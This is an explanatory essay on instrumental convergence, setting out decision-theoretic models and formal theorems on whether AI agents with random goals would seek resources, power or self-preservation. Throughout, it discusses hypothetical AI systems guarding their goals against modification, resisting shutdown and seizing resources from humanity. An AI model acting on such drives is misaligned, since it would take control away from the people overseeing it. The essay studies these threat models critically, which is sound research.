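# Instrumental convergence and resource acquisition: what the argument assumes about how agents decide

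## What is claimed about resources, and where does decision theory come in?

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same means. A final goal, also called a terminal goal or intrinsic desire, is something an agent wants for its own sake. An agent that wants to compute digits of pi and an agent that wants to make paperclips could both use energy, computers and raw materials, and both would get less done if somebody switched them off. A convergent instrumental goal is a means that agents with most final goals would have reason to pursue, and acquiring resources is the standard example.

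People who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) care about the claim because, if it is true, they can predict part of what a powerful system would do without knowing its goals. The prediction requires some assumption about how the agent decides. An agent that never looks past its next act has no reason to stockpile resources, so we must assume at least some planning. It is less clear whether that assumption is enough. Decision theorists disagree about how a rational agent should choose in certain odd cases, of which Newcomb's problem is the best known, and a prediction about all rational agents might depend on which theorists are right.

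### The original statements

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published in a conference volume in 2008) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. According to Omohundro, these systems would model their own operation and improve themselves, clarify their goals, come close to rational economic behaviour, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. Almost all of them would also guard their goals against modification. His companion paper, *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), gives a shorter list of efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity.

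The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its name and usual wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological pull. He pointed out that people have no drive to fill out a tax return, though filing taxes is a fairly convergent goal in modern societies. His thesis is that certain things would raise an agent's chance of achieving its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discussed five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resource acquisition. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* lists the same five and uses nearly the same wording.

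Bostrom paired this with what he called the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. If that is right, an observer can't infer what an agent wants from its intelligence alone, and convergent means are one of the few remaining ways to predict its behavior.

Bostrom counted very basic things as resources, such as time, space, matter and free energy. Their value depends on the technology for using them. With mature technology, an agent could turn them into computers that run its mind faster or for longer, into backup systems, or into defences. He argued that even modest goals would not limit how many resources an agent sought. An agent that cared only about what happens on its home planet could still use matter from elsewhere to calculate the best use of that planet and to fortify it. An agent whose only goal was to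 make 32 paperclips could keep acquiring equipment to recheck that it had made 32.

Bostrom specifies that the agent in the paperclip case keeps testing only as long as no other act has higher expected utility. Suppose the chance of a miscount starts at one in a thousand and each test divides it by ten. The seventh test then lowers that chance by less than one in a billion. Any disadvantage of testing that outweighs this gain, even a faint preference for stopping, ends the process.

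By self-improvement, Omohundro means a system changing its own software or hardware. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2009), a talk put online by his company, Self-Aware Systems, he explained that this is attractive because more efficient algorithms or faster learning improve a system's performance for the rest of its future. He expected systems to modify themselves carefully, since a change that subtly altered their goals would do lasting damage, judged by their current goals. Bostrom counts gains in rationality, intelligence and information as cognitive enhancement, but lists faster algorithms for the agent's own mind under technology. The working distinction is between altering the agent and acquiring things outside it, though extra processors can count as both.

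### Three claims that often run together

"AI systems will seek resources" can mean at least three things:

1. Having more resources would help an agent with most final goals.
2. Most agents would pursue resources.
3. Most agents would pursue resources to such a degree that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) calls these Goal Realization, Goal Pursuit and Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. He notes that several recent authors, including Leonard Dung, define instrumental convergence by usefulness alone and then assume or argue that pursuit follows. Bostrom's sentence includes both usefulness and pursuit, joined by "implying".

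In *Instrumental Divergence*, a 2024 philosophy paper, J. Dmitri Gallow denies that agents will pursue whatever is useful to them. Being a billionaire might well help him achieve his ends, he writes, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money, and he might fail anyway. Whether an agent should pursue something depends on what the attempt would require, how likely it is to succeed, how bad failure would be, and what else the agent could be doing. An agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would delay the milk by gathering resources first. Gallow also warns that the usefulness claim can become true by definition. If "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without sacrificing anything, then having more power is never bad, but the same is true of having birthday candles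 that require no sacrifice.

Some people have answered Gallow that a superintelligent agent could acquire resources so easily that it would pursue the ones useful to it. He replies that a downside is something the agent does not want, so anyone who assumes the downsides of acquiring resources are small has assumed something about the agent's desires. This is convincing for downsides like effort or delay, which an agent may or may not mind. It is less convincing when acquiring them uses up the same thing the agent is trying to gain. A paperclip maker that uses up steel to find steel loses paperclips it could have made, and better technology reduces that loss whatever the agent thinks of effort. Bostrom's remarks on acquisition getting easier are mostly about this second kind of downside. He argues that once self-reproducing space probes exist, building and launching a single one would be enough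 to start settling much of the observable universe.

Thorstad mainly disputes the inference that agents' pursuit of resources would lead to catastrophe. He says that money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Most people want a salary, but few commit robbery to get more, and almost nobody seeks control over all of humanity. Anyone who predicts catastrophe has to show that AI agents would care so little about disempowering humanity that they would be willing to do it to gain power.

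The bank example works because Thorstad has several goals, some of which count against robbery. Bostrom's pi calculator has only one goal, which gives it no reason not to take atoms from people. But Bostrom predicts only that it would turn on humanity if it expected to get more digits that way than by continuing to cooperate. So the catastrophic claim depends heavily on agents' goals and situations, as well as on how they decide. The decision procedure matters most for the pursuit claim, because an agent needs some rule for choosing to get from "this would be good to have" to "I will go and get it."

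### Utility, lotteries and plans

The usual rule is to maximise expected utility. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how well it satisfies the agent's final goals. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities on the supposition that the agent does the act:

EU(A) = Σ P_A(w) × U(w)

Here A is the act, w ranges over the possible outcomes, U(w) is the utility of w, and P_A(w) is the probability of w supposing that the agent does A.

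Suppose an agent's utility is the number of paperclips it makes. It can start production now and make 100 for certain, or it can first search for more steel. It will make 150 if it finds some, but only 40 if it doesn't, because of the lost time. With an 80% chance of finding steel, searching has an expected utility of 0.8 × 150 + 0.2 × 40 = 128, which is more than 100, so the agent searches. With a 50% chance, the expected utility is 95, so it starts production at once. The break-even chance is about 55%. The steel would be worth the same to the agent whether the chance of finding it was 80% or 50%. This illustrates Gallow's billionaire point that the value of having a resource does not settle whether an agent goes after it.

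Decision theorists would call the search a lottery, meaning a probability distribution over final outcomes (here, 150 paperclips with probability 0.8 and 40 with probability 0.2). They represent a series of choices with a decision tree, a diagram of choices and chance events that ends in outcomes. A plan specifies what to do at every choice the agent might face. For example, one plan is to search, then start production if steel turns up and otherwise produce with what is left. Other authors call a plan a contingency plan, a strategy or a policy. Given the probabilities of the chance events, each plan produces a lottery.

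Theorists disagree about how an agent should move through a decision tree. A sophisticated chooser predicts its own later choices and picks the best act now given those predictions. A resolute chooser picks the best plan at the start and keeps to it. The two behave alike if the agent expects to follow the best plan, but they can choose differently if it foresees that it will want to abandon that plan. Gallow calls sophisticated choice the orthodox view. He adds that an agent able to bind its later self, as Ulysses did by having himself tied to the mast, would behave just like a resolute chooser.

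Gallow defines an outcome as the full course of events, including the agent's own acts, so an agent may dislike searching for steel even if it likes what the steel would become. Since the orthogonality thesis gives him no grounds for favouring any particular goal, he draws the agent's utility function at random from a distribution that favours no outcome in advance. He then asks whether the agent's chance of picking a given act from a menu of n is greater than 1/n, which is a much weaker test than whether the agent will probably pick it. Even by this test he found no general bias towards acquiring resources, though he did find one towards acts that leave more choices for later.

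### Newcomb's problem

The formula leaves open how to calculate P_A, the probabilities on the supposition that the agent does A. The choice of method makes no difference in most decisions. Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first described in print in 1969, is the standard case where it matters.

A very reliable predictor has set out two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one. You may take only the opaque box, or both. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if it expected you to take both. Nothing you do now changes what is in the boxes.

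| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
| --- | --- | --- |
| You take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by the outcomes it is evidence for. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there, and its expected value is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both boxes has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so an evidential decision theorist takes one box.

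Causal decision theory evaluates an act by what it causes. A causal decision theorist takes both boxes because the choice cannot cause money to appear or vanish, so taking both leaves them $1,000 richer than taking one, whatever probability they give to the million being there.

Functional decision theory evaluates an act by what would follow if the agent's decision procedure gave that output. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's forecast depends on that same procedure. If the procedure outputs "one box", an accurate predictor will have filled the opaque box, so the functional decision theorist takes only that box.

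Gallow notes that all three theories fit the formula above and differ only in how they understand P_A. A Newcomb-like problem is any decision in which some feature of the world, such as a prediction, depends on how the agent decides without being caused by the act. The search for steel is not such a problem, because whether there is steel in the ground does not depend on how the agent decides, and the three theories give the same values, 128 against 100. Bostrom mentions evidential decision theory only in a footnote, where he suggests that an agent might adopt altruistic goals because doing so would be evidence that similar agents elsewhere had done the same.

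### The dispute over Gallow's draft

In 2023 Gallow posted an earlier version of *Instrumental Convergence?* online for comment. In it, he discussed one-off decisions first and then sequences of decisions, starting with a Newcomb-like case in which an agent can pay to stay ignorant of a prediction about itself.

One commenter objected that instrumental convergence is about getting into a better position to pursue your goals later, so a model of one-off decisions leaves out what matters, and the Newcomb-like case is a distraction. The commenter also claimed that convergence would show up whatever decision theory the agent used. They gave no proof of this, but did sketch an environment of a million time steps in which an agent with a random utility function could gather resources or improve its technology early and use them afterwards.

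Gallow answered that he had never assumed his agent would face a Newcomb problem. He had used the case only to explain the difference between sophisticated and resolute choice, which matters because a resolute chooser treats a sequence of decisions as a single choice among plans. The commenter accepted that but raised a different objection. Gallow had shown that a resolute agent with randomly drawn goals is equally likely to prefer either of two given plans. The commenter argued that almost all of the best plans could still begin by improving technology.

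Gallow and the commenter disagreed about what ordinary planning with randomly drawn goals would produce. The commenter expected most of the sampled agents to build up their capacities early. Gallow replied that the extra plans this made possible would count in its favour and its unpredictability would count against it, and that he had no idea which would outweigh the other. So neither was defending the view that convergence needs a special answer to Newcomb's problem.

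## Is planning several steps ahead enough to make resource-gathering moves likely?

Gallow starts with an agent that makes only one choice. This agent has no later choices to plan for, so any pattern in its behaviour comes only from expected utility and randomly drawn goals. Comparing it with an agent that makes several choices shows what planning adds.

### One choice and nothing after it

Gallow draws a utility at random for each history (a full course of events, the agent's acts included). He puts three main conditions on the draw:

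1. Equal means: the average utility he expects is the same for every history. Call it μ.
2. Symmetry: a history is as likely to be some amount better than μ as it is to be that amount worse.
3. Independence: learning how much the agent likes some histories gives no information about how much it likes the others.

He also assumes that there are finitely many histories and that utilities vary continuously, so exact ties have probability zero.

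Knowing only that an agent has goals rules out very little about what it will choose. Gallow's Proposition 1 is that if acts A and B have different expected consequences, infinitely many utility functions favour A and infinitely many favour B. Some set of histories must be more probable under A than under B. An agent that gives every history in that set the same high utility, and every other history the same low one, will prefer A. An agent that reverses these utilities will prefer B. This result is compatible with instrumental convergence, which is a claim about most agents and allows for exceptions.

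Under Gallow's conditions, the agent is exactly as likely to prefer A to B as B to A, whatever the two acts are (Proposition 3).

The steel example shows why. Starting production at once had utility 100, finding steel 150 and searching in vain 40, so with an 80% chance of success the paperclip maker searched. If the average utility μ is 100, the mirror-image agent turns a utility 50 above μ into one 50 below it, and so gives the three histories 100, 50 and 160. Searching is worth 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 160 = 72 to this agent, which is less than 100, so it starts production at once.

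Symmetry and independence make these two agents equally likely. Every utility function has a mirror image like this, and flipping the utilities reverses every preference between acts, so agents that would search are exactly as likely as agents that wouldn't. Gallow's proof is more technical but uses the same symmetry. He writes the difference between the two expected utilities as a weighted sum of independent random numbers, each symmetric about zero, and shows that the sum is also symmetric about zero.

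The mirror-image agent most wants to look for steel and fail to find any. This is an odd desire, but Gallow takes the orthogonality thesis literally, so he has no grounds for excluding such agents.

Proposition 3 also limits convergence in one-off choices. No act can have more than an even chance of being the best, however useful it looks to us, because it would have to beat every other act on the menu, and its chance of beating any particular one is only 1/2.

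### Acts that leave less to chance

When there are three or more acts, some can still be likelier choices than others. To show this, Gallow makes a stronger assumption: he draws every utility independently from the same normal distribution (the bell curve), with mean μ and standard deviation σ. An act's expected utility is a weighted average of the utilities of the histories it might lead to, and averages vary less than single draws do. The standard deviation of the expected utility of A is

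σ × √(Σ P_A(w)²)

The square root equals 1 if A is certain to lead to one history, and it shrinks as A spreads its probability over more histories. Gallow describes acts with a smaller square root as leaving more up to chance. According to his Proposition 4, an act that leaves less up to chance is more likely to be the best one available, with everything else fixed.

Suppose act A leads to one history for certain, B to one of two equally likely histories, and C to one of four. No history can come from more than one act.

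| Act | Standard deviation of expected utility | Chance of being best | Chance of coming second | Chance of being worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: one history | σ | 38% | 24% | 38% |
| B: two histories | 0.71σ | 33% | 34% | 33% |
| C: four histories | 0.50σ | 29% | 42% | 29% |

For three independent normal variables with the same mean, the chance that A's is the largest is 1/4 + arcsin(r)/2π, where

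r = σ_A² / √((σ_A² + σ_B²)(σ_A² + σ_C²))

Here r is 1/√(1.5 × 1.25) = 0.73, which gives 0.25 + 0.13 = 0.38. Gallow reports the same three percentages for his own illustration of the proposition.

If we compare any two of these acts, each is still equally likely to have the higher expected utility. But an act usually needs an unusually high expected utility to beat both of the others, and C rarely has one, because a history the agent values highly is likely to be averaged with three that it doesn't. C's expected utility is also rarely unusually low, so C comes second more often than A or B does.

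This result holds only if the histories include the agent's own act. Gallow calls a choice of that kind a "grand world" decision. In a "small world" decision, two different acts can lead to the same outcome, and some acts may then have no chance of being the only best one. Suppose an agent cares only about which of three end states comes about, and it can either bring about any one of them for certain or leave the outcome to chance. The gamble is worth an average of the three utilities, which can't exceed the highest of them, so no goals make the gamble better than all three certain acts.

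If histories include the act, an agent might enjoy not knowing what is coming, and the gamble can be the best choice. More generally, Gallow's Proposition 2 is that for any act in a grand world decision, infinitely many utility functions make it the only best act. An agent could give a high utility to every history in which it does that act, for example. Gallow thinks predictions about real agents should use grand world decisions. He argues that if we want to know whether an agent that calculates pi will stop to turn people into raw material, we shouldn't assume away the possibility that it would rather keep calculating.

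By Proposition 5, each act in a grand world decision with n acts has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being the best. An act has a 1/2 chance of beating any one other act, so if these comparisons were independent, its chance of beating all n − 1 others would be exactly 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. They aren't quite independent, because an act that beats one alternative probably has a high expected utility, which improves its chances against the next. The true chance is therefore at least that high. With three acts the minimum is 25%, not far below the 29% for C, but with ten acts it is only 1/512, or about 0.2%.

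Gallow doesn't think any of this helps the case for resource acquisition, because he sees no reason to expect that acquiring resources generally leaves less up to chance. The whole history after the agent's choice has to be more predictable, not just the end state. When a reader of his draft suggested that a world without other agents would be more predictable, Gallow replied that a plan to eliminate people might depend at many stages on how they respond, which could make it very unpredictable. Similarly, an agent that seizes a mine may have a steady supply of ore once it has control, but the attempt to seize it could go in many directions.

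He also warns against exaggerating the size of the effect. A person asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either.

### Ten prizes

Planning becomes relevant when the agent has more than one choice to make. In Gallow's example, an agent sees a new prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. There are ten prizes, a to j, and an agent that reaches the tenth day takes j. A history records what the agent chose and which prize it got, so there are ten histories. Each history's utility is drawn independently from the same normal distribution.

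Two kinds of agent would work through the game differently. A resolute chooser compares ten whole plans on the first day: take a, wait one day and take b, wait two days and take c, and so on. Each plan leads to one history for certain, so none leaves more to chance than the others, and each has a 1/10 chance of being the best. Nine of the ten plans begin with waiting, so the agent waits on the first day with probability 9/10.

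A sophisticated chooser reasons backward from the last day. It knows that it would take j on the tenth day, so on the ninth day it would take i only if it preferred i to j. On the eighth day it would compare h with the better of i and j. On the first day, it therefore compares a with the best of the other nine. It has a 1/2 chance of preferring a to any particular one of them but only a 1/10 chance of preferring a to them all, so this agent also waits with probability 9/10.

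The agreement is easier to see in a shorter game with four prizes, worth 6, 2, 9 and 5 to the agent. The resolute chooser sees that the best of the four plans is to wait for the third prize. The sophisticated chooser works out that on the third day it would take the 9 rather than wait for the 5. It would therefore wait on the second day, since 9 is more than 2, and on the first, since 9 is more than 6.

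Nine-tenths is far above the limit of one half for an act in a one-off choice. The limit doesn't apply here because waiting is not tied to a single lottery. The outcome of waiting depends on the agent's later choices, which it will make according to the same goals it has now.

If an agent cares about the future as much as before but expects to choose a prize at random after waiting, then it values waiting at the average of the nine remaining prizes. The agent is now comparing two fixed lotteries, so Proposition 3 applies and it waits only half the time. Caring about what happens later therefore produces the bias only if the agent also expects to choose well when the time comes.

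The effect depends on the number of prizes. The agent waits half the time with two prizes, two-thirds of the time with three, and 99% of the time with a hundred. The effect also depends on waiting having no drawback that all agents share, which the condition of equal means guarantees. If we drop that condition and make every agent lose one standard deviation of utility for waiting at all, the chance of waiting on the first day with ten prizes falls from 90% to about 66%. If they lose one and a half standard deviations, the chance is roughly even. Gathering resources nearly always takes time, so it matters whether agents in general would mind the delay, and under Gallow's conditions they don't.

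### Whole plans and first moves

The commenter on Gallow's draft proposed applying Gallow's 1/n test to first moves instead of whole plans. The commenter could accept Proposition 3 and still expect most of the best plans to share a first move, as in the prize game. Any two of the game's ten plans, such as "take a" and "wait one day, then take b", have even odds against each other. Each plan has exactly a 1/10 chance, so there is no convergence when the test is applied to plans. But there are only two first moves, taking a and waiting, and the agent waits with probability 9/10, well above the 1/2 that the test uses for two options.

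That seems right, because predicting that agents will gather resources means predicting a kind of move, which many different plans could include. Gallow applies the test this way when he says the agent in the prize game is very likely to wait, but not when he replies to another reader of the draft, who asked whether nearly every goal apart from suicide would benefit from self-preservation. He answered that, for any plan that includes self-preservation and any other plan, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. This is true of each pair, given his conditions, but it doesn't settle the reader's question, because if nine out of ten equally promising plans keep the agent alive, there is a nine in ten chance that the best plan is one of them.

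*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) defines convergent instrumental goals in terms of an agent's first move. The agent chooses between two moves, each leading to its own smaller decision tree. A feature of trees is a strictly convergent instrumental goal if an agent with randomly drawn goals is more likely to choose the move whose tree ranks higher on that feature. The weak version requires only that the agent be at least as likely to choose that move, and the absolute version requires that it do so with probability 1. The agent judges each tree by the best lottery it could reach there. This requires it to be certain that its utilities will not change and that it will keep maximising expected utility, and Tarsney explicitly assumes both. These assumptions also explain why the resolute and sophisticated choosers agree about the prizes, since an agent that is certain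 of both can treat the best plan in a tree as the plan it would follow.

Counting plans can't show what an agent is likely to do unless we also know how it picks one. Nine of the ten plans in the prize game begin by waiting, whoever is playing, but an agent that always takes the first thing on offer would still take prize a. *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* argues that, for AI systems in general, convergence doesn't come from the space of possible plans alone. To predict bad outcomes, we need to know something about how the system tends to select plans, which could involve its goals, its rules of thumb or the optimisation algorithms it uses. In the prize game, we assume that the agent picks the best plan for its goals, and that those goals are equally likely to favour any of the ten.

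### More plans, but less predictable ones

Gallow had told the commenter that he did not know which of two effects would be larger. An early move makes extra plans possible, but those plans are unpredictable, which by Proposition 4 makes each of them less likely to be the best.

A small example shows that either can be. Suppose an agent can build something immediately, with two designs to choose from, or gather materials first, which would give it four different designs. Each design is a separate plan with its own possible histories, and the utilities come from the same normal distribution as before. The two immediate designs have certain results. The chance that the best plan begins with gathering depends on how uncertain the other four are:

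| Equally likely results of each gathering plan | Chance that the agent gathers first |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 67% |
| 4 | 48% |
| 16 | 36% |

Four of the six plans involve gathering, so when each plan's result is certain, the agent gathers two-thirds of the time. When each plan has four possible results, the advantage gathering gets from having more plans almost disappears. With sixteen possible results, the agent usually builds immediately, and gathering would have to offer about forty designs for the odds to be even.

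Uncertainty can't always reverse the bias, however. If the agent had only one design available immediately, it would gather resources at least half the time, no matter how unpredictable the results were. By Proposition 3, even a single gathering plan would beat that design half the time, and extra plans can't make gathering less likely.

The chance that an agent gathers resources also depends on when its uncertainty is resolved. In the steel example, an agent with randomly drawn goals can start production now, with one certain result, or search, with a 50% chance of finding steel, and then use one of two designs. If it has to commit to a design before it knows whether there is steel, it has two plans that involve searching, and it searches about 63% of the time. If it can find out first, it has four such plans, because it can use one design if it finds steel and the other if it doesn't, and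 it searches about 69% of the time. Steel is equally hard to predict in both cases. So whether resource gathering leaves too much to chance depends partly on how much the agent will learn before its next choice.

### Russian roulette

An agent with a bias towards having more choices need not have a bias towards staying alive, even though dead agents don't choose anything. Gallow gives a counterexample in which an agent can either take a safe option, which certainly keeps it alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a 1/6 chance of dying. If it plays and survives, it faces the same choice again, and so on.

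Playing might lead to more choices, while the safe option leads to none. Gallow considers a resolute agent that is equally likely to choose any plan. If the game allows at most nine rounds, the agent has ten plans, from never playing to playing all nine times, and only one begins with the safe option. The agent therefore plays at least once with probability 9/10. Averaged over the ten plans, its chance of surviving the game is only about 50%.

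He is right that a chance of more choices is different from a guarantee of them. But his assumption that all plans are equally likely exaggerates the effect. Unlike the plans in the prize game, these plans leave different amounts to chance, and they overlap, because every plan that involves playing includes the history in which the first shot kills the agent. With at most two rounds, there are three plans, so his assumption gives a 67% chance of playing. If we instead draw a utility for each history from the normal distribution, the chance is 64%. As the maximum number of rounds increases, this chance rises but levels off at roughly three-quarters, whereas under his assumption it approaches 100%.

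Gallow adds that a sophisticated agent would take the safe option more often than a resolute one would. This difference also seems to come from the stipulation. If the two agents have the same utilities, they make the same first move, because nothing in this game gives an agent a reason to abandon the plan it thought best at the start.

Much of the agents' willingness to play does not come from gaining more choices. By Proposition 3, half of all agents with randomly drawn goals would play a one-round game, even though surviving it leads to no further choice. These agents treat death as one more possible history, and they are as likely to rate it above average as below.

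The safe option in this game also leaves the agent alive with nothing further to decide, whereas agents that stay alive usually have more decisions to make. Suppose instead that there is one round, and that an agent still alive afterwards, whether or not it played, chooses among nine further histories. Playing now puts those choices at risk and offers nothing extra in return, and the chance that the agent plays falls from 50% to about 38%. With a hundred histories, it falls to about 24%. The same bias towards more choices now favours survival, which fits Gallow's conclusion that everything depends on the details of the decision. The same is true of resources. If steel gives agents more choices later, most agents with randomly drawn goals will look for it, provided that the search doesn't make their plans too unpredictable. Planning ahead gives them no general reason to look for steel if they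 would have just as many choices without it.

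## What do the formal results prove, and do they reach resources?

The prize game and the search for steel are single cases, in which we could count the agent's later choices by hand. Three papers prove results about whole classes of decisions. All three assume an agent that always finds and follows the best plan for its goals. They differ in what those goals can be about and in what it means to have more options. Only one paper's model includes anything called a resource.

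### Power as a larger set of lotteries

Tarsney describes an agent's position by the set of lotteries over final outcomes available to it. The agent can choose between plans at random, so if two lotteries are available, every mixture of them is too. An agent has more power, in this sense, when the set is larger.

He draws the agent's utility function at random, subject to three conditions:

1. Symmetry: any assignment of utilities to outcomes is as likely as the same utilities dealt out to the outcomes in a different order.
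2. Regularity: every range of utility functions has some positive probability, however small.
3. Non-uniformity: the agent has probability zero of valuing all outcomes equally.

These conditions are weaker than Gallow's, even though both lists include a condition called symmetry. Suppose almost every agent loves one outcome, which differs from agent to agent, and finds all the others almost worthless. Gallow's conditions exclude this population, because an outcome's utility is far above its average much more often than it is equally far below. Tarsney's conditions allow it, as long as the few remaining agents are varied enough that every range of utility functions has a nonzero probability. He counts something as convergent only if it is convergent under every distribution that meets his conditions.

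He compares positions in four ways, and Propositions 1 to 4 give the result for each. His three kinds of convergence, from strongest to weakest, are absolute, strict and weak, and weak convergence allows even odds.

| Relation | Position A gives more power than position B if ... | Strongest convergence that holds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inclusion | A's lotteries include all of B's and some others | Strict |
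| Interiority | B's lotteries all lie in the interior of A's set | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | A's lotteries include all of B's and some others, once we relabel the outcomes in B | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | B's lotteries all lie in the interior of A's set, once we relabel the outcomes in B | Strict |

Under inclusion, every lottery available in B is also available in A. If the agent's favourite lottery is in B, the agent is therefore at worst indifferent between A and B and tosses a coin. Some utility functions rank one of A's extra lotteries above everything in B, and regularity gives those functions a positive probability, so the agent chooses A more than half the time.

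### Why the interior matters

A lottery lies in the interior of a set if every sufficiently similar lottery is also in the set. If the best lottery that B offers an agent lies in the interior of A's set, then in A the agent can move a small probability ε from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more, gaining ε times the difference in utility. Only an agent that values all outcomes equally would gain nothing, and such agents have probability zero.

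Suppose a city will build a bridge, a tower or a ship, and an agent can spend money to influence which. With its present funds, the agent can make any one of them up to 60% likely, while each of the others stays at least 20% likely. With more funds, it can make its favourite 80% likely, while each of the others stays at least 10% likely. We can set the agent's utility at 1 for its favourite, 0 for its least favourite and m, between 0 and 1, for the remaining one. The agent's highest achievable expected utility is 0.6 + 0.2m with its present funds and 0.8 + 0.1m with more. The gain is 0.2 − 0.1m, which is at least 0.1 for every such agent.

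Because the gain is never zero, the agent will also accept some risk to get it. Suppose that trying to raise the money has a probability p of leaving the agent with its least favourite outcome for certain. The agent tries if

(1 − p)(0.8 + 0.1m) > 0.6 + 0.2m

This holds for p up to 25% if m is 0, and up to about 11% if m is 1. So every agent in this example would accept a 10% risk of its worst outcome to get more money, whichever of the three it wants the city to build. Tarsney states more generally that any agent with non-uniform utilities will accept a small enough risk to reach a position that is better by interiority. If the position is better only by inclusion, some agents will accept a risk to reach it, but those whose favourite lottery was already available won't.

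But interiority is a very strict condition. Every lottery in the interior gives every outcome some chance, so if the agent can already guarantee one outcome, no other position can be more powerful in this sense than its current one. The paperclip maker that could start production at once and make 100 paperclips for certain was in that situation, so we can't use Proposition 2 to predict whether it will look for steel.

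The two permuted relations apply more widely, since they depend only on the shape of the set and not on which outcomes the agent can bring about. But the extra lotteries an option offers may then attract no additional agents to it. In Tarsney's example, going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). Going down offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the labels of outcomes 1 and 2 turns the "up" lottery into the first "down" lottery, so going down gives more power by permuted inclusion. But an agent goes up if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 and down if it prefers 2 to 1, and these preferences are equally likely. The second "down" lottery appeals only to agents that prefer 2 to 1, which would have gone down without it.

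How we describe outcomes also affects which propositions we can use. Inclusion and interiority require that some outcomes be reachable after either move. In Gallow's grand world decisions, outcomes include the agent's first move, so two different moves can't lead to the same outcome. Of the four relations, only permuted inclusion can then hold between two moves, and it guarantees only weak convergence.

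Tarsney concedes that an agent might care about its own acts, including seeking power, and that absolute convergence would then fail. He sees no clear reason why weak or strict convergence should also fail, provided that an aversion to seeking power is no more likely than an attraction to it. For example, suppose one move leads to a choice between x and y, and the other leads only to x. An agent that cares only about x and y makes the first move whenever it prefers y and chooses at random otherwise, so it makes the first move 75% of the time. If it cares so much about its own acts that the three possible histories have independent utilities, it makes the first move 67% of the time, which is still more than half.

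### Power as average achievable reward

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses a different model, the Markov decision process. The agent moves between a finite number of states, and the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. Each state has a reward, and the rewards represent the agent's final goals. The agent maximises its total reward over an endless future, but multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t, where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as the same reward now.

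They define the power of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward in s itself, V*(s, γ) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can get starting from s, and the average is over the possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward the agent gets for starting in s, which it can't affect. The factor in front turns the total into something like an average reward per step, so the measure stays finite as γ approaches 1.

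Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. A shutdown state that the agent can never leave has power 1/2, because the agent gets the same reward forever and the average draw is 1/2. A hub, from which the agent must move to one of two permanent states, has power 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

Whether an agent will choose the hub over shutdown is a separate calculation. Call the shutdown state's reward x, the hub's h, and the larger of the two permanent rewards M. If we multiply both totals by 1 − γ, shutdown is worth x and the hub is worth (1 − γ)h + γM. The chance that a uniform draw x falls below a given number between 0 and 1 is that number. The chance that the hub is better is therefore the average value of (1 − γ)h + γM, which is

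(1 − γ) × 1/2 + γ × 2/3 = 1/2 + γ/6

An agent that cares only about the next step chooses the hub half the time, however much power the hub gives it, while one that cares almost equally about all future steps chooses it two-thirds of the time.

Gathering resources usually takes longer than a single step. If the agent must pass through k states before it can choose between n permanent ones, the same reasoning gives a chance of (1 − γ^k)/2 + γ^k × n/(n + 1). The delay can cancel a very large gain in options:

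| Discount factor | Two permanent states, after one step | 99 permanent states, after ten steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 58% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 65% | 67% |
| 0.99 | 66.5% | 94% |
| Close to 1 | 66.7% | 99% |

An agent with a discount factor of 0.5 has essentially no bias towards the 99 states, even though it plans over an endless future and makes no mistakes. So being able to plan ahead isn't enough to create this bias. The agent must also care about rewards as distant as the benefits of the resources, and the orthogonality thesis gives us no reason to expect that it will.

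### What "most" means in the theorems

The uniform distribution simplified the arithmetic, but Turner and colleagues don't rely on it. They take a reward function and consider all its permutations, meaning every way of assigning the same rewards to the states. One act tends to be optimal over another if, for every reward function, at least as many of its permutations favour the first act as favour the second. They apply the same test to probability distributions over reward functions.

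Proposition 6.9, one of the two main results, holds at every discount factor. Act A tends to be optimal over act B if what the agent can do after A contains a copy of what it can do after B. There is a copy if swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every sequence of states the agent can visit after B into one it can visit after A, step for step. The agent must also have no other way into the states that A and B lead to.

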